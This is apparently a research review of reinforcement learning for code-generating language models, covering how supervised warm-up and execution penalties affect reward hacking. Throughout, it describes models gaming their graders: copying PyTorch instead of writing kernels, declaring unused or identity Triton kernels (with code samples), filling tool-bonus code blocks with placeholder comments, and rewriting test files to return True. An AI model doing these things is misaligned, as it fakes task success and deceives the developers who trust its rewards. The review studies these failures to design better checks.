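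In early experiments with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Baronio and colleagues saw frequent copying, though they give no rate. Sometimes the model pasted the PyTorch call into its answer, and sometimes it wrote a faulty kernel inside an error handler that fell back on PyTorch when the kernel failed. It also defined its program as an extension of the reference program, so the new program inherited the working method and needed no kernel.

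They explain this through the normalization of advantages. If the model cannot write a correct kernel, the copies are probably the only programs with a positive reward, and dividing by the group's standard deviation makes their advantages large. Their single-turn training used 16 responses per task, so the effect is easy to calculate:

| Group of 16 responses | Advantage of the copy | Advantage of the honest kernel |
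|---|---|---|
| 15 failures, one copy | 3.87 | none in group |
| 14 failures, one copy, one honest kernel at half PyTorch's speed | 3.26 | 1.87 |
| 14 failures, one copy, one honest kernel at twice PyTorch's speed | 1.73 | 3.34 |

In the first group, each failure has an advantage of only −0.26. Because the group has only two reward values, a copy with a reward of 0.01 would have the same advantage of 3.87, so a designer who wants to stop the copying has to lower its reward to that of a failure. Normalization strengthens the effect, but even without dividing by the standard deviation, the copy would have an advantage of 1.22 and would still be the only response that training reinforces.

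Baronio and colleagues gave a reward of 0 to programs that used PyTorch's neural-network functions, error handlers or the empty statement found in the inheriting programs. They also switched to QwQ-32B, a stronger model that writes correct kernels more often. Switching models might not be enough by itself, because a genuine but slow kernel still gets a lower reward than a copy (middle row of the table). Before training, QwQ-32B matched or beat PyTorch's speed on only 23 percent of test tasks, even with 16 parallel attempts of eight turns each.

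QwQ-32B did find a partial version of the same shortcut. Some KernelBench tasks chain several operations, and a good solution fuses them into one kernel to avoid writing intermediate results to memory and reading them back. The model fused simple operations, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, but left the convolution, which takes most of the computing time, in PyTorch. This resembles a CAD script that builds the main body and omits the difficult feature, except that PyTorch still performs the convolution.

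In the same study, Baronio and colleagues also tried a reward closer to an execution penalty. They gave credit for code that compiled or ran, and the model began to produce kernels that compiled but were not necessarily correct. A penalty of the same size for failing to compile would produce the same GRPO advantages as a bonus for compiling, because those advantages depend only on differences between rewards. In another experiment, they raised the weight on correctness from 0.3 to 1. QwQ-32B then concentrated on producing correct kernels and explored faster ones less, and the training reward levelled off and eventually fell.

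*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger base model and Triton, a language for writing kernels in Python. A program that fails to compile or gives a wrong output gets a reward of 0. A correct one gets $\sigma(s - 0.8)$, where $s$ is its speed relative to code from PyTorch's own compiler and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A correct program that only matches the compiler's speed therefore gets 0.55, more than half of the maximum reward. One that doubles the compiler's speed gets 0.77, and even an extremely slow one gets 0.31.

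Tehrani and colleagues list six ways in which programs did this. A program can call the PyTorch operation directly, define a kernel and never use it, run a kernel and discard its output, or put the kernel in a branch that never executes. The other two, identity kernels and no-op kernels, are harder to spot because the custom kernel does run and its output does feed into the answer. Suppose the task is to multiply a matrix by some weights and apply a softmax, which turns each row into probabilities:

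```python
# Identity kernel: PyTorch computes the answer, the kernel copies it
def forward(self, x):
    probs = torch.softmax(x @ self.weights, dim=-1)
    return copy_kernel(probs)

# No-op kernel: the kernel multiplies the input by one
def forward(self, x):
    same_x = scale_kernel(x, 1.0)
    return torch.softmax(same_x @ self.weights, dim=-1)
```

Both functions return the right answer, and PyTorch does all the useful computation in each. The extra kernel takes time to run, so a direct PyTorch call would usually score slightly higher for speed. Adding the kernel makes sense only if something else requires one, such as the wording of the task or a check on the code. Tehrani and colleagues use a check that traces the program from its entry point and assigns 0 if it cannot reach any custom kernel. An identity kernel passes this check, so they added a language model as a second judge. They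 don't say whether the disguised versions appeared before or after the check was introduced, or how often they appeared.

### Code that does nothing

When code is only a means to an answer, a model can also skip writing it. In *DeepEyesV2*, Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that answers questions about images and writes Python to help, for example to enlarge part of a picture or calculate a value from a chart. They first tried reinforcement learning without warm-up on Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model.

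Early in the first pilot run, the model occasionally wrote Python, and the code was often faulty. It gradually stopped writing code and settled on a short chain of reasoning followed by a direct answer. Hong and colleagues describe no penalty for failed code in this run. The change doesn't require one, because broken code probably makes a correct answer less likely, and wrong answers already score lower.

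For the second pilot they added a bonus for using tools, which they took from an earlier system. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyes*, had defined the reward as

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{format}} + \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{acc}} > 0]\,R_{\text{tool}}$$

The first term scores the answer and the second penalises badly structured output. The model gets the bonus $R_{\text{tool}}$ only if the answer is correct and it used a tool at least once. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats tool use as a yes-or-no condition and points out that this condition gives no guidance on which tools to call.

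With the bonus, the model wrote correct, runnable code at first. As training continued, it converged on exactly one code block per question, which typically held only placeholder comments. Hong and colleagues call this reward hacking. They plot the number of tool calls during the run but do not report what share of the blocks held only placeholders.

The bonus explains why the model writes only one block and fills it with comments. A second block adds nothing to the reward. The bonus doesn't depend on what the block contains, and comments are the safest contents because Python ignores them. Suppose the model answers 60 percent of questions correctly without code and 55 percent when it writes real code, because bugs sometimes mislead it. A correct answer is worth 1 and the bonus is worth 0.5.

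| What the model does | Answers correct | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 60% | 0.60 |
| Writes real code | 55% | 0.83 |
| Writes a placeholder block and answers directly | 60% | 0.90 |

The bonus makes real code earn more reward than no code, but the placeholder earns more than both. A larger bonus would not change that order, because the second and third rows multiply the share of correct answers by the same factor. Real code earns more than the placeholder only if it makes the answers more accurate.

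The same bonus had worked for Zheng and colleagues. They also trained Qwen2.5-VL without warm-up, and its accuracy on V\*, a benchmark that asks about small details in large images, rose from 71.2 to 90.1 percent. The model used the tool clumsily at first, then frequently, and finally selectively. Two differences from the pilot run could explain the better result. First, the only tool was a zoom that takes coordinates and returns part of the image, so a call could be useless but could not be empty like a code comment. Second, they had filtered their fine-detail questions to keep those the model could solve once it saw the right region, which corresponds to raising the accuracy in the second row of the table above.

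### What a penalty, a zero floor and a bonus each explain

The rewards in these runs can be compared by what a failed program gets and what a trivial one gets.

| Run | Failed program | Trivial program |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, outcome score only | 0 | 0 if the table is wrong |
| Fan and colleagues, without the process score | 0 | partial credit for column names and row count |
| Zhang and colleagues, final reward | −10 if the script is missing or unparseable | credit for having no violations, less for a poor match with the reference |
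| Baronio and colleagues | 0 | 1.3 for a copy, before the added checks |
| Tehrani and colleagues | 0 | about 0.5, unless a check catches it |
| Hong and colleagues, first pilot | no separate deduction for code | full accuracy reward for a correct direct answer |
| Hong and colleagues, second pilot | no separate deduction for code | accuracy reward plus the bonus |

Only the PowerShell reward has an explicit penalty for invalid code, and Zhang and colleagues say this is the version that suppressed the deletions. So none of these runs shows a penalty producing trivial programs where a zero floor had not.

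A trivial program that earns a substantial reward can be the better choice even under a zero floor, where failed programs score zero. Suppose a model's honest kernels are correct 10 percent of the time and run at half PyTorch's speed, while its copies of the PyTorch code always work. Under Baronio and colleagues' formula, the expected reward is 0.08 for an honest kernel and 1.3 for a copy. The break-even penalty from the two-program model is (0.08 − 1.3) / 0.9, or about −1.4. Because this is negative, copying is the better choice even with no penalty.

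A penalty matters more when a trivial program earns no reward for its output. Under Fan and colleagues' outcome score, a wrong table and a crash both score 0. Deducting points for crashes would make the wrong table score higher, giving the policy the incentive to avoid runtime errors that Fan and colleagues attribute to it. The nearest practical example is the kernels that only compiled, although the designers in that case used a bonus for success instead of a penalty.

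The tool bonus explains why the model in the second pilot wrote a code block at all, and why one empty block was enough. It cannot explain why the model in the first pilot stopped writing code, because that run had no bonus.

### Hacking, weakness or good sense

A model that writes bad code may be right to avoid writing code. In the first pilot run, the user asked a question about an image, and answering it directly was legitimate. Other work on visual agents suggests that an agent may lose little by not using tools. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), an agent that eventually stopped using its tools scored only about one point higher than an agent that had never had any. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) found that training mainly reduced the errors that tools cause on questions the model could already answer, and did much less to help the model use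 tools on questions it could not answer alone.

The same study shows the limits of this defence. Its researchers inspected 370 difficult questions that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong without tools both before and after training, and also got wrong after training with a zoom tool available. The model had not called the tool on 271 of them. It might have got some of these wrong even if it had called the tool, but not calling it had no benefit.

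A very short kernel can also be a valid optimisation. Some of the original KernelBench tasks contained redundant operations, or had answers that a program could produce by filling in a constant. Tehrani and colleagues removed such tasks from their version of the benchmark because these tasks measured little about a model's ability to write kernels.

A model may produce empty output because it is hacking the reward or because it cannot do the task. The training reward helps to tell these apart, because only hacking keeps it high. When Zhang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to Qwen3-1.7B without supervised training, the average reward dropped to the penalty for malformed output, the lowest score available, and stayed there. The model repeated the template from the prompt or filled its fields with empty strings and unintelligible text. Zhang and colleagues stopped the run early.

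*LEGO-RL* (2026) reports a collapse that looks even more like abstention, though the model was not settling on short, safe replies. The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was being trained to solve programming tasks by issuing commands. In a typical late attempt, it wrote the commands as text in its reply and never called the tool that would run them. Over 29 steps, the training reward fell from 0.351 to 0.050 and the reward on held-out tasks fell from 0.230 to 0.014, while replies grew from about 650 tokens per turn to about 2,400.

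A third example is harder to classify. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in software projects, with a reward of 1 if the tests passed and 0 otherwise. Within 30 steps, its outputs had shrunk to about four tokens and hardly varied. The author interprets this as the model retreating to a safe output because it could not solve the task. The reward scheme gives little support for this interpretation, because a four-token output that fixes nothing scores 0, the same as an ambitious patch that fails, and when every output in a group fails, all their advantages are zero. A preference for safety is therefore only one possible cause, and the author also blames the clipping rule and the low solve rate.

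Sometimes the model loses only the format it needs to call tools. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct began to confuse the special markers that open a tool call with those that end a reply. Its calls became invalid, although the researchers found that its underlying ability to use tools had not fully disappeared. The number of successful calls would fall in the same way if a model had learned to avoid calling tools.

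By this standard, the outcome-only result from Fan and colleagues is a poor example of reward hacking. The outcome score is 1 for a correct table, so accuracy on the test tasks equals the average outcome score. The model trained on that score alone ended with lower accuracy, and therefore a lower outcome score, than the model trained on the full reward, probably because it learned less from a sparse signal. Renaming columns does fit the definition, since it raises the partial score without doing the work, but there is little evidence that it happened often.

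Copying PyTorch is a form of reward hacking, but it also reflects a lack of ability. Baronio and colleagues argue that reward hacking tends to emerge when a model's abilities fall short of the task. The reward counted keeping the PyTorch version as a fallback as a success, even though the task was to replace it. A programmer might sensibly keep such a fallback. Greater ability reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. QwQ-32B, for example, fused the easy operations and left the convolution unchanged. After Baronio and colleagues blocked these shortcuts, multi-turn training raised the share of test tasks that QwQ-32B solved from 56 to 82 percent, so the difficulty of the tasks did not force it to cheat.

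The placeholder comments are the hardest to excuse because they could not have improved any answer. The model had also written runnable code earlier in the same run, so it had at least some of the ability it later stopped using.

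## What supervised warm-up changes

Supervised warm-up changes which programs a policy tends to write, while the reward for any given program stays the same. A plain box that scored 0.3 before warm-up still scores 0.3 afterwards. But a policy that has imitated thousands of correct programs tends to write fewer boxes, and its attempts at the real part run more often. The same reward can then push training toward attempting the real part and away from boxes.

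### What imitation alters before the first reward

The earliest gains from SFT tend to be in formatting. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) tracked this in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, using a card game where the model combines four numbers into a formula equal to 24. At checkpoint 10 of SFT, 80 percent of the steps in the model's answers broke the required format, and the model solved none of the test problems. By checkpoint 30, format errors had fallen to 1 percent and the model solved 10 percent.

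Samaraweera, Supun and Perera (2026), in *Selective Left-Shift*, give a fuller breakdown for code. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on fewer than 1,000 verified programs in Julia, a scientific-computing language that is scarce in training data. They then sorted its solutions to a standard set of programming problems by outcome:

| Outcome | Before training | After SFT | After SFT and reinforcement learning |
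|---|---|---|---|
| Does not compile | 45.9% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Crashes while running | 7.5% | 13.8% | 9.4% |
| Runs, wrong output | 2.5% | 27.7% | 26.4% |
| Correct | 44.0% | 57.9% | 63.5% |

After SFT, 85.6 percent of programs ran to the end, up from 46.5 percent. The share of correct programs rose much less, because many programs that would once have failed to compile now ran and gave a wrong answer. Of the programs that ran, 95 percent were correct before SFT and 68 percent after. In the two-program model, this means $p_a$ rose and $q_a$ fell.

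The higher success rate still outweighs the lower quality. If the grader gives 1 for a correct program and 0 for a trivial program, which always runs, the break-even penalty rises from about 0.8 before SFT to 4.0 after it.

Imitation also changes which programs the policy attempts. Making the demonstrated programs more likely makes others less likely, because probabilities sum to one. If no demonstration uses a plain box for a complicated part, the policy should write fewer scripts that do so. But some demonstrations are themselves trivial programs, such as the emptied PowerShell scripts that GPT-4o wrote.

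### The threshold after warm-up

In the CAD example, the box script runs 98 percent of the time and scores 0.3, and the real attempt scores 0.9 when it runs. Suppose warm-up raises the real attempt's success rate from 0.40 to 0.75 and changes nothing else. The trivial program now has the higher expected reward only if

$$c > \frac{0.75 \times 0.9 - 0.98 \times 0.3}{0.98 - 0.75} = \frac{0.381}{0.23} \approx 1.66$$

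Warm-up raises the threshold from about 0.11 to above 1, so at a penalty of $c = 1$ the real attempt now has the higher expected reward, at 0.43 against 0.27 for the box. If a weaker warm-up raised the success rate to only 0.60, the threshold would be 0.65, and $c = 1$ would still favour the box.

The sampled groups change too. At a success rate of 75 percent, a group with six ambitious attempts and two boxes will most often contain five successes and one failure:

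| Rollouts | Reward, failure at −1 | Advantage | Reward, failure at 0 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five ambitious successes | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| One ambitious failure | −1 | −2.42 | 0 | −1.82 |
| Two trivial programs | 0.3 | −0.34 | 0.3 | −0.96 |

In the group with one success and five failures, each box had an advantage of 0.99 under the penalty. Here its advantage is −0.34, so the update makes boxes less likely. The penalty still weakens this effect somewhat, because penalizing the one crash lowers the group mean from 0.64 to 0.51, closer to the box's score.

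Averaged over every possible number of successes among the six attempts, the advantages of the ambitious programs add up to about +0.71 under the penalty, so the result depends less on luck than it might seem. At a success rate of 40 percent, the same average is −1.05. When the average is positive, the feedback loop can run in reverse, with more ambitious attempts giving the policy more practice at the hard operations.

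Where the update includes a KL term, warm-up usually changes that as well, because the reference model is now the fine-tuned one. Treat each program type as a single output with expected reward $R$, and let $\beta$ be the weight on the KL term. The policy that best balances reward against the KL term satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(\text{box})}{\pi(\text{real})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{box})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{real})} \; e^{(R_{\text{box}} - R_{\text{real}})/\beta}$$

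Suppose the box gets 0.1 more reward than a real attempt and $\beta$ is 0.1. If the reference model writes nine boxes for every real attempt, the policy will write about 24 boxes for every real attempt. If the reference model writes nine real attempts for every box after warm-up, the policy will still write about three real attempts per box. These figures are only illustrative because GRPO rescales rewards within each group.

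In practice, the pull toward the reference model is often weak or absent. In *CAD-Coder*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to turn written descriptions into CadQuery scripts, with $\beta$ set to 0.001. At that weight, a reward gap of 0.1 between two outputs multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by $e^{100}$, so the reference model's preference hardly matters. Samaraweera and colleagues include a KL term in their formula but set its weight to zero. In such runs, the demonstrated style can persist only while the rewards do not favour something else.

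### AutoTriton with and without warm-up

In *AutoTriton*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning with and without warm-up on a task with a trivial solution. They trained Seed-Coder-8B-Reasoning, an open 8-billion-parameter model, to rewrite PyTorch operations as Triton kernels.

For SFT they assembled 14,102 examples. DeepSeek-R1 wrote some of the kernels from instructions, and PyTorch's own compiler produced others, which a language model then made more readable. They kept only kernels whose output matched the PyTorch version on test cases, and each example also contained step-by-step reasoning. Reinforcement learning used 6,302 tasks, most of them new and some deliberately harder, with the reward

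$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the code is valid Triton and passes all tests} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reward has a floor of zero and no execution penalty. A rule-based check decides whether the code counts as Triton, to stop the model from earning the reward with ordinary PyTorch.

Li and colleagues also counted how many outputs lacked `@triton.jit`, the line that declares a Triton kernel. TritonBench-T has 166 tasks and the first level of KernelBench has 100.

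| Training | TritonBench-T, correct | KernelBench level 1, correct | TritonBench-T, no kernel declared | KernelBench level 1, no kernel declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6% | 10% | 66 | 10 |
| SFT only | 34.9% | 29% | 4 | 4 |
| SFT, then the full reward | 39.2% | 36% | 5 | 6 |
| SFT, then a reward without the Triton check | not reported | not reported | 18 | 25 |

They then ran reinforcement learning without SFT. The reward curve rose clearly in this run too, but most of the programs were hacks. The typical one declared a Triton kernel, never called it and left the work to PyTorch. In outline:

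```python
@triton.jit
def relu_add_bias_kernel(...):      # valid Triton, never called
    ...

class ModelNew(nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        x = self.conv(x)
        x = torch.relu(x)
        return x + self.bias
```

This program can earn the full reward despite the Triton check. The check confirms that the text contains a valid kernel, and the tests confirm that the output is correct, but neither confirms that the kernel produced the output. A program in plain PyTorch would fail the check and score 0, so the fallback earns the reward only because the program also contains the unused kernel.

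The counts in the table would miss this hack, since a program with an unused kernel still declares one. The table also has no row for the run without SFT, so the evidence for that run is the reward curve and a statement that most instances behaved this way, without an exact rate.

In the CAD example, a higher success rate made the real part worth more than the box. Warm-up clearly made a difference here too, but it did not make an honest kernel worth more than a PyTorch fallback. Correct output earns 1 whether or not the program uses its kernel. After SFT, the model's kernels passed on about 35 percent of TritonBench-T tasks, whereas a fallback should pass almost every time, so the fallback still had the higher expected reward.

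More likely, warm-up made the hack rare at the start. The verified demonstrations taught the model to write kernels and use them, so few groups would have contained a fallback for training to reinforce. The reinforcement learning was also short, with one pass through the tasks in about 100 batches of 64.

The run without the Triton check supports this reading. It started from the same kind of warm-up, but the number of outputs with no kernel rose from 4 to 18 on one benchmark and from 4 to 25 on the other. The model went back to using PyTorch once PyTorch alone could earn the reward. Even with the check, Li and colleagues often saw outputs that used a real kernel for a simple step but left a convolution in PyTorch. They describe such low-quality solutions as highly prevalent in all the models they evaluated.

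### Runs that hacked and runs that failed to learn

Without warm-up, the outcome depends largely on what the untrained model can already write. Seed-Coder could presumably write working PyTorch, so once it added an unused kernel to that code, the program earned a reward and training reinforced it. If nothing a model writes earns a reward, training has nothing to reinforce, and the model learns neither the task nor a hack.

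*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) trains agents to choose tools with no more access rights than a task needs. Qwen3-4B-Thinking failed to learn this when GRPO was applied directly. The reward quickly fell to nearly zero and stayed there because the model struggled to produce valid tool calls. When GRPO started from an SFT checkpoint, the reward rose steadily. The PowerShell model that Zhang and colleagues trained without SFT failed in a similar way to the Qwen model without SFT.

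Jin and colleagues report both outcomes, on tasks that do not involve writing code. Reinforcement learning without SFT hardly converged, which they attribute to the untrained model's poor grasp of the task format and its resulting very low scores. In one example, the reward rose while the success rate stayed flat or low, which they say happens when training starts from scratch or from an early SFT checkpoint. This fits the definition of reward hacking and suggests that a very short warm-up offers little protection. But the example consists only of the two curves, so it does not show whether the model had found anything like a trivial program.

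They also started GRPO from 16 SFT checkpoints of Qwen2.5-7B on the card game. The first ten had success rates between 20 and 50 percent, and reinforcement learning added at most 1.3 points to them. With the last six, the largest gain was 6.4 points, but the success rate fell in three cases. With groups of four and a success rate of 20 percent, about two groups in five would contain no success, which could explain the small gains from the earliest checkpoints but not why results from the later ones varied so much.

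Samaraweera and colleagues give the most detailed argument for warm-up. Their reward is the share of tests passed plus a smaller score for build quality, which gives a program some credit for compiling, or a little credit for having few errors if it does not compile. They argue that syntax errors keep the rewards in an untrained model's groups nearly equal, whereas after SFT the programs compile and pass different numbers of tests. They also discard every group that lacks a fully correct program, so the starting success rate matters even more.

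Their ablation gives this only weak support. Rewards varied much more without SFT, especially on hard problems, but that run also used problems of random difficulty, while the main run used easier, selected ones. Problem selection alone has a large effect. When reinforcement learning started from the SFT model, it reached 68.6 percent on the Julia benchmark with selected problems and 52.2 percent with random ones, which is below the 57.9 percent the model scored before reinforcement learning.

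The untrained model also solved 44 percent of the Julia benchmark, so successes on easy problems were not scarce. The argument better fits Ballerina, a language for cloud services that is almost absent from training data. Qwen3-8B solved 4.4 percent of the Ballerina problems before SFT and 56.0 percent after it, but the ablation covered only Julia.

In *DRTriton*, Guo, Lin and Yang (2026) make the same argument for Triton, where they expected most of the untrained model's programs to fail to compile. Their figures suggest that rewards would have been sparse but not absent. The untrained model wrote correct kernels for 23 percent of single-operation tasks, with a search step that makes little difference on programs this short. SFT on 2,026 examples raised this to 30 percent, and the first stage of reinforcement learning raised it to 82 percent. Their grader also checks that the program uses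 each kernel by replacing it with one that does nothing. An untrained model therefore could not earn reward for unused kernels, and reinforcement learning alone might have produced slow progress instead of hacking.

### The CAD ablation

Guan and colleagues ran the closest test on CAD. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 8,000 description-script pairs and then on 1,500 examples with written reasoning, before applying GRPO with eight scripts per description. They measured shape error by Chamfer distance, the average squared distance from points sampled on each surface to the nearest sampled point on the other. Values in the table are multiplied by 1,000.

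| Training | Mean distance | Median distance | Invalid scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 202.35 | 169.86 | 98.83% |
| SFT only | 74.55 | 0.33 | 5.33% |
| Full method without SFT | 76.20 | 0.95 | 5.33% |
| Full method without reasoning examples | 17.34 | 0.20 | 4.95% |
| Full method | 6.54 | 0.17 | 1.45% |

The run without SFT still learned, ending with as few invalid scripts as SFT alone and with half of its parts close to the target. But its mean error was more than ten times that of the full method, so a minority of its parts must have been badly wrong.

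Those bad parts could be trivial shapes, but the numbers are not enough to establish this, because the model trained only with SFT had almost the same mean error and had never received a reward it could hack. Guan and colleagues do not report any plain boxes or say which operations each model used.

The reward could have favored trivial parts. A script that failed got a geometric reward of 0, and a valid one got between 0.01 and 1, decreasing linearly as the distance grew to 0.5. A distance of 0.2, about the average for the untrained model's valid scripts, would earn 0.60. If a trivial script with that score always ran, a near-perfect attempt would have to run more than about 60 percent of the time to earn more on average. The untrained model produced a valid script about 1 percent of the time and the fine-tuned model about 95 percent, so warm-up could have moved the policy from below that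 threshold to above it.

It is also unclear how much supervised training the ablation removed. The version without SFT may still have included the 1,500 reasoning examples, which would have given the model a small warm-up. This would help explain how it learned to write valid scripts at all, because at the untrained model's rate, about 91 percent of groups of eight would contain no valid script.

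Warm-up also did not guarantee that scripts stayed valid. When Guan and colleagues dropped a separate reward for correct formatting and kept only the geometric reward, the model began to write invalid code after about 200 steps, and training stopped early.

### Warm-up without demonstrations

A warm-up can also use an easier reward instead of examples. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RL Grokking Recipe* on puzzles where the model designs a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented the programming notation for the study, so the model could not have seen it before. In the main set, the factory has to accept a robot only if its tape contains a certain sequence of colours.

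Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. When it was trained with a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, it learned nothing because all the rewards in a group were equal. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the share of tests passed for about 100 steps. This score rose and then levelled off, but fewer than 1 percent of programs passed every test.

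They switched back to the pass-or-fail reward at that point. The success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly, and the model eventually solved nearly all the puzzles.

Learning can start from a very low success rate because the runs sample so many programs. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each, or 768 programs. If one program in a thousand passed every test, about half of all steps would contain a success. GRPO strongly reinforces a success when it is the only one in its group.

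The easier reward could itself encourage trivial programs. A factory that accepts every robot passes all the tests in which acceptance is correct, so it earns partial credit without reading the tape. Sun and colleagues do not describe such programs, though their presence would fit the early levelling-off. Such a factory earns nothing under the pass-or-fail reward, which is a good reason to use the easier reward only briefly.

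On a harder set of puzzles, the model passed a slightly larger share of tests after this kind of warm-up, but it never solved a whole puzzle. Practising on other puzzles first was an alternative, but it worked only when those puzzles were related to the main set. Puzzles about matching colour patterns prepared the model for the main set, but equally difficult puzzles that treated the colours as binary numbers did not.

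Other warm-up methods train on the model's own attempts. *From Imitation to Reward Discovery* (2026) compares one such on-policy warm-up with SFT on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. After either warm-up, about half the attempts contained an invalid action. But immediate repeats of the same invalid action made up 3.93 percent of all actions after SFT and 0.66 percent after the on-policy warm-up. A penalty on every failed action would therefore apply to such repeats about six times as often after SFT.

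### Warm-up combined with a penalty

None of the comparisons so far tests warm-up and an execution penalty together. A direct test would train four models, with and without warm-up and with and without a penalty, and count the operations in their programs. Separate studies offer partial evidence for each combination:

| | Failed programs score zero | Failed programs score below zero |
|---|---|---|
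| With warm-up | Li and colleagues: more correct kernels, with some work left in PyTorch | Kolodiazhnyi and colleagues: fewer invalid CAD scripts and better shapes |
| Without warm-up | Li and colleagues: mostly unused kernels | Zhang and colleagues: reward stuck at the penalty for malformed output |

The threshold formula predicts that trivial programs will be most common in the lower right cell. Zhang and colleagues' PowerShell model instead failed to learn, probably because it could not produce the required output format. A trivial program avoids the penalty only if it runs, so the prediction applies to models that can write simple programs reliably and hard ones only sometimes. The PowerShell run therefore does not test the prediction.

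*ASTER* (2026) has no execution penalty, but it comes closer to the direct test in one respect, because it varies the warm-up and tracks how often the model calls its tools while reasoning. Without a warm-up, the model persistently drifted towards minimal tool use, much as Hong and colleagues' first pilot model stopped writing code. One of the three warm-ups used worked solutions with some calculations rewritten as code. After that warm-up, tool use rose at first, then fell to a low level, and performance soon stopped improving. *InfoAgent* (2025), which studies an agent that searches for information, also found fewer tool calls without supervised fine-tuning.

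Including more tool calls in the demonstrations does not ensure that a model keeps using its tools during reinforcement learning. *PRIOR* (2026) applies identical reinforcement learning to models fine-tuned on examples with few, a moderate number of, or many tool calls. All three reached similar accuracy. The model fine-tuned on the fewest calls kept using its tools, while the one fine-tuned on the most increasingly avoided them.

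*EmbodyAgent* (2026) combines SFT with an explicit penalty for each error, in agents that act in a simulator by writing Python. It softens the penalty during training. If a block of code does not parse, the system samples up to two replacements before using any simulator steps, and it ends an attempt after four blocks with runtime errors. Such measures raise the effective success rate of ambitious code, just as warm-up does, so an experiment on warm-up would need to hold them constant.

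### What the ablations confound

SFT gives a model knowledge as well as practice, because the demonstrations often come from a stronger model, such as DeepSeek-R1 for Triton or DeepSeek-V3 for CadQuery. Without SFT, the model might never discover that knowledge through rewards. More examples are not always better. Guan and colleagues got a mean error of 6.54 after SFT on 8,000 high-quality examples and 9.89 after SFT on 70,000 medium-quality ones.

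Extra computation is a weaker explanation. In *CAD-Coder*, SFT took 7 hours and GRPO took 146 on the same eight processors, so skipping SFT reduced the total by less than 5 percent. In *AutoTriton*, SFT took about a fifth of the processor time. Giving that time to the run without SFT would make the comparison fairer, but a model that was already earning its reward by writing kernels it didn't use would probably have kept doing so.

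Greater skill is harder to rule out as an explanation. To prevent copying, Baronio and colleagues switched to a stronger model without adding demonstrations. If skill protects against reward hacking, a stronger model should need less warm-up. Demonstrations should help even when they teach no new skill if their style matters. SFT in *AutoTriton* changed both skill and style, so its results cannot separate the two effects.

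Giving every model some SFT but varying its content is one way to separate these explanations. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) does this with command-line agents, applying the same reinforcement learning after either narrow or more varied SFT. After narrow SFT, reinforcement learning improved performance on familiar tasks but worsened it on other benchmarks, which the researchers consider consistent with reward hacking. After varied SFT, it improved performance on the other benchmarks, whether the reward was pass-or-fail or gave partial credit. Ordinary overfitting could also explain the result after narrow SFT, and varied examples may teach more skills as well as a different style.

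## When warm-up fails or teaches the exploit

A model can learn exploits from warm-up examples that contain them. Warm-up can also fail because the model copies the style of good answers without the substance, or because the examples cover too few skills. Imitation can leave a model's outputs too similar for reinforcement learning to improve it. None of the experiments below deducts reward when code crashes, so they test warm-up but not the execution penalty.

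### Examples that contain the exploit

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task that a model can either solve or cheat on. The model has to combine several given numbers, each used exactly once, into an expression that equals a target. One Python file holds the numbers, the target and an empty slot for the expression, a second file tests the result, and the model can rewrite both.

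The training reward is 1 if the test file returns True and 0 otherwise, plus a basic score for formatting. Khalifa and colleagues also checked each expression against the original puzzle, but did not use the result in training. They count a rollout as a hack if it passes the test without solving the original puzzle.

Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini for the warm-up. When o4-mini could not find an answer, it sometimes rewrote the test to return True. The researchers kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the test, which is a common way to clean synthetic data. About 1.2 percent of these, fewer than 200, were hacks. The filter could not remove them because it relied on the same test that the hacks had disabled.

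Without SFT, only two of eight models learned to hack during GRPO, and the other six got better at the puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues then gave those six the warm-up. All six started reinforcement learning with a hacking rate near zero, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached 80 to 90 percent during training and over 96 percent in the final evaluation. Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero, and Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20 percent.

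GRPO can amplify a very rare hack. If a policy hacks in 1 percent of rollouts, about 8 percent of groups of eight contain a hack, so a batch of 32 groups has two or three such groups. Because o4-mini cheated on puzzles it could not solve, the student may have learned to cheat mainly on hard puzzles. Honest attempts fail on those puzzles, so a lone hack in a group gets a large advantage.

Khalifa and colleagues compared how two of the models hacked. The last three rows give shares of the hacks produced when the model always picks its most likely next token.

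| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Training | SFT, then reinforcement learning | reinforcement learning only |
| Hacking rate, most likely token | 96.3% | 60.7% |
| Hacking rate, random sampling | 85.0% | 60.0% |
| Hacks that remove the check | 99.97% | 0% |
| Hacks that change the target | 0% | 100% |
| Hacks that change the given numbers | 0% | 6.8% |

The 7B model disabled the test, as o4-mini had done. The 3B model found a different exploit by itself, writing an expression it could evaluate and changing the target to match. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the examples taught a specific method as well as a willingness to cheat. This is plausible, but the models also differ in size. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the other model that hacked without SFT, would make a better comparison, but they do not break down its hacks by type.

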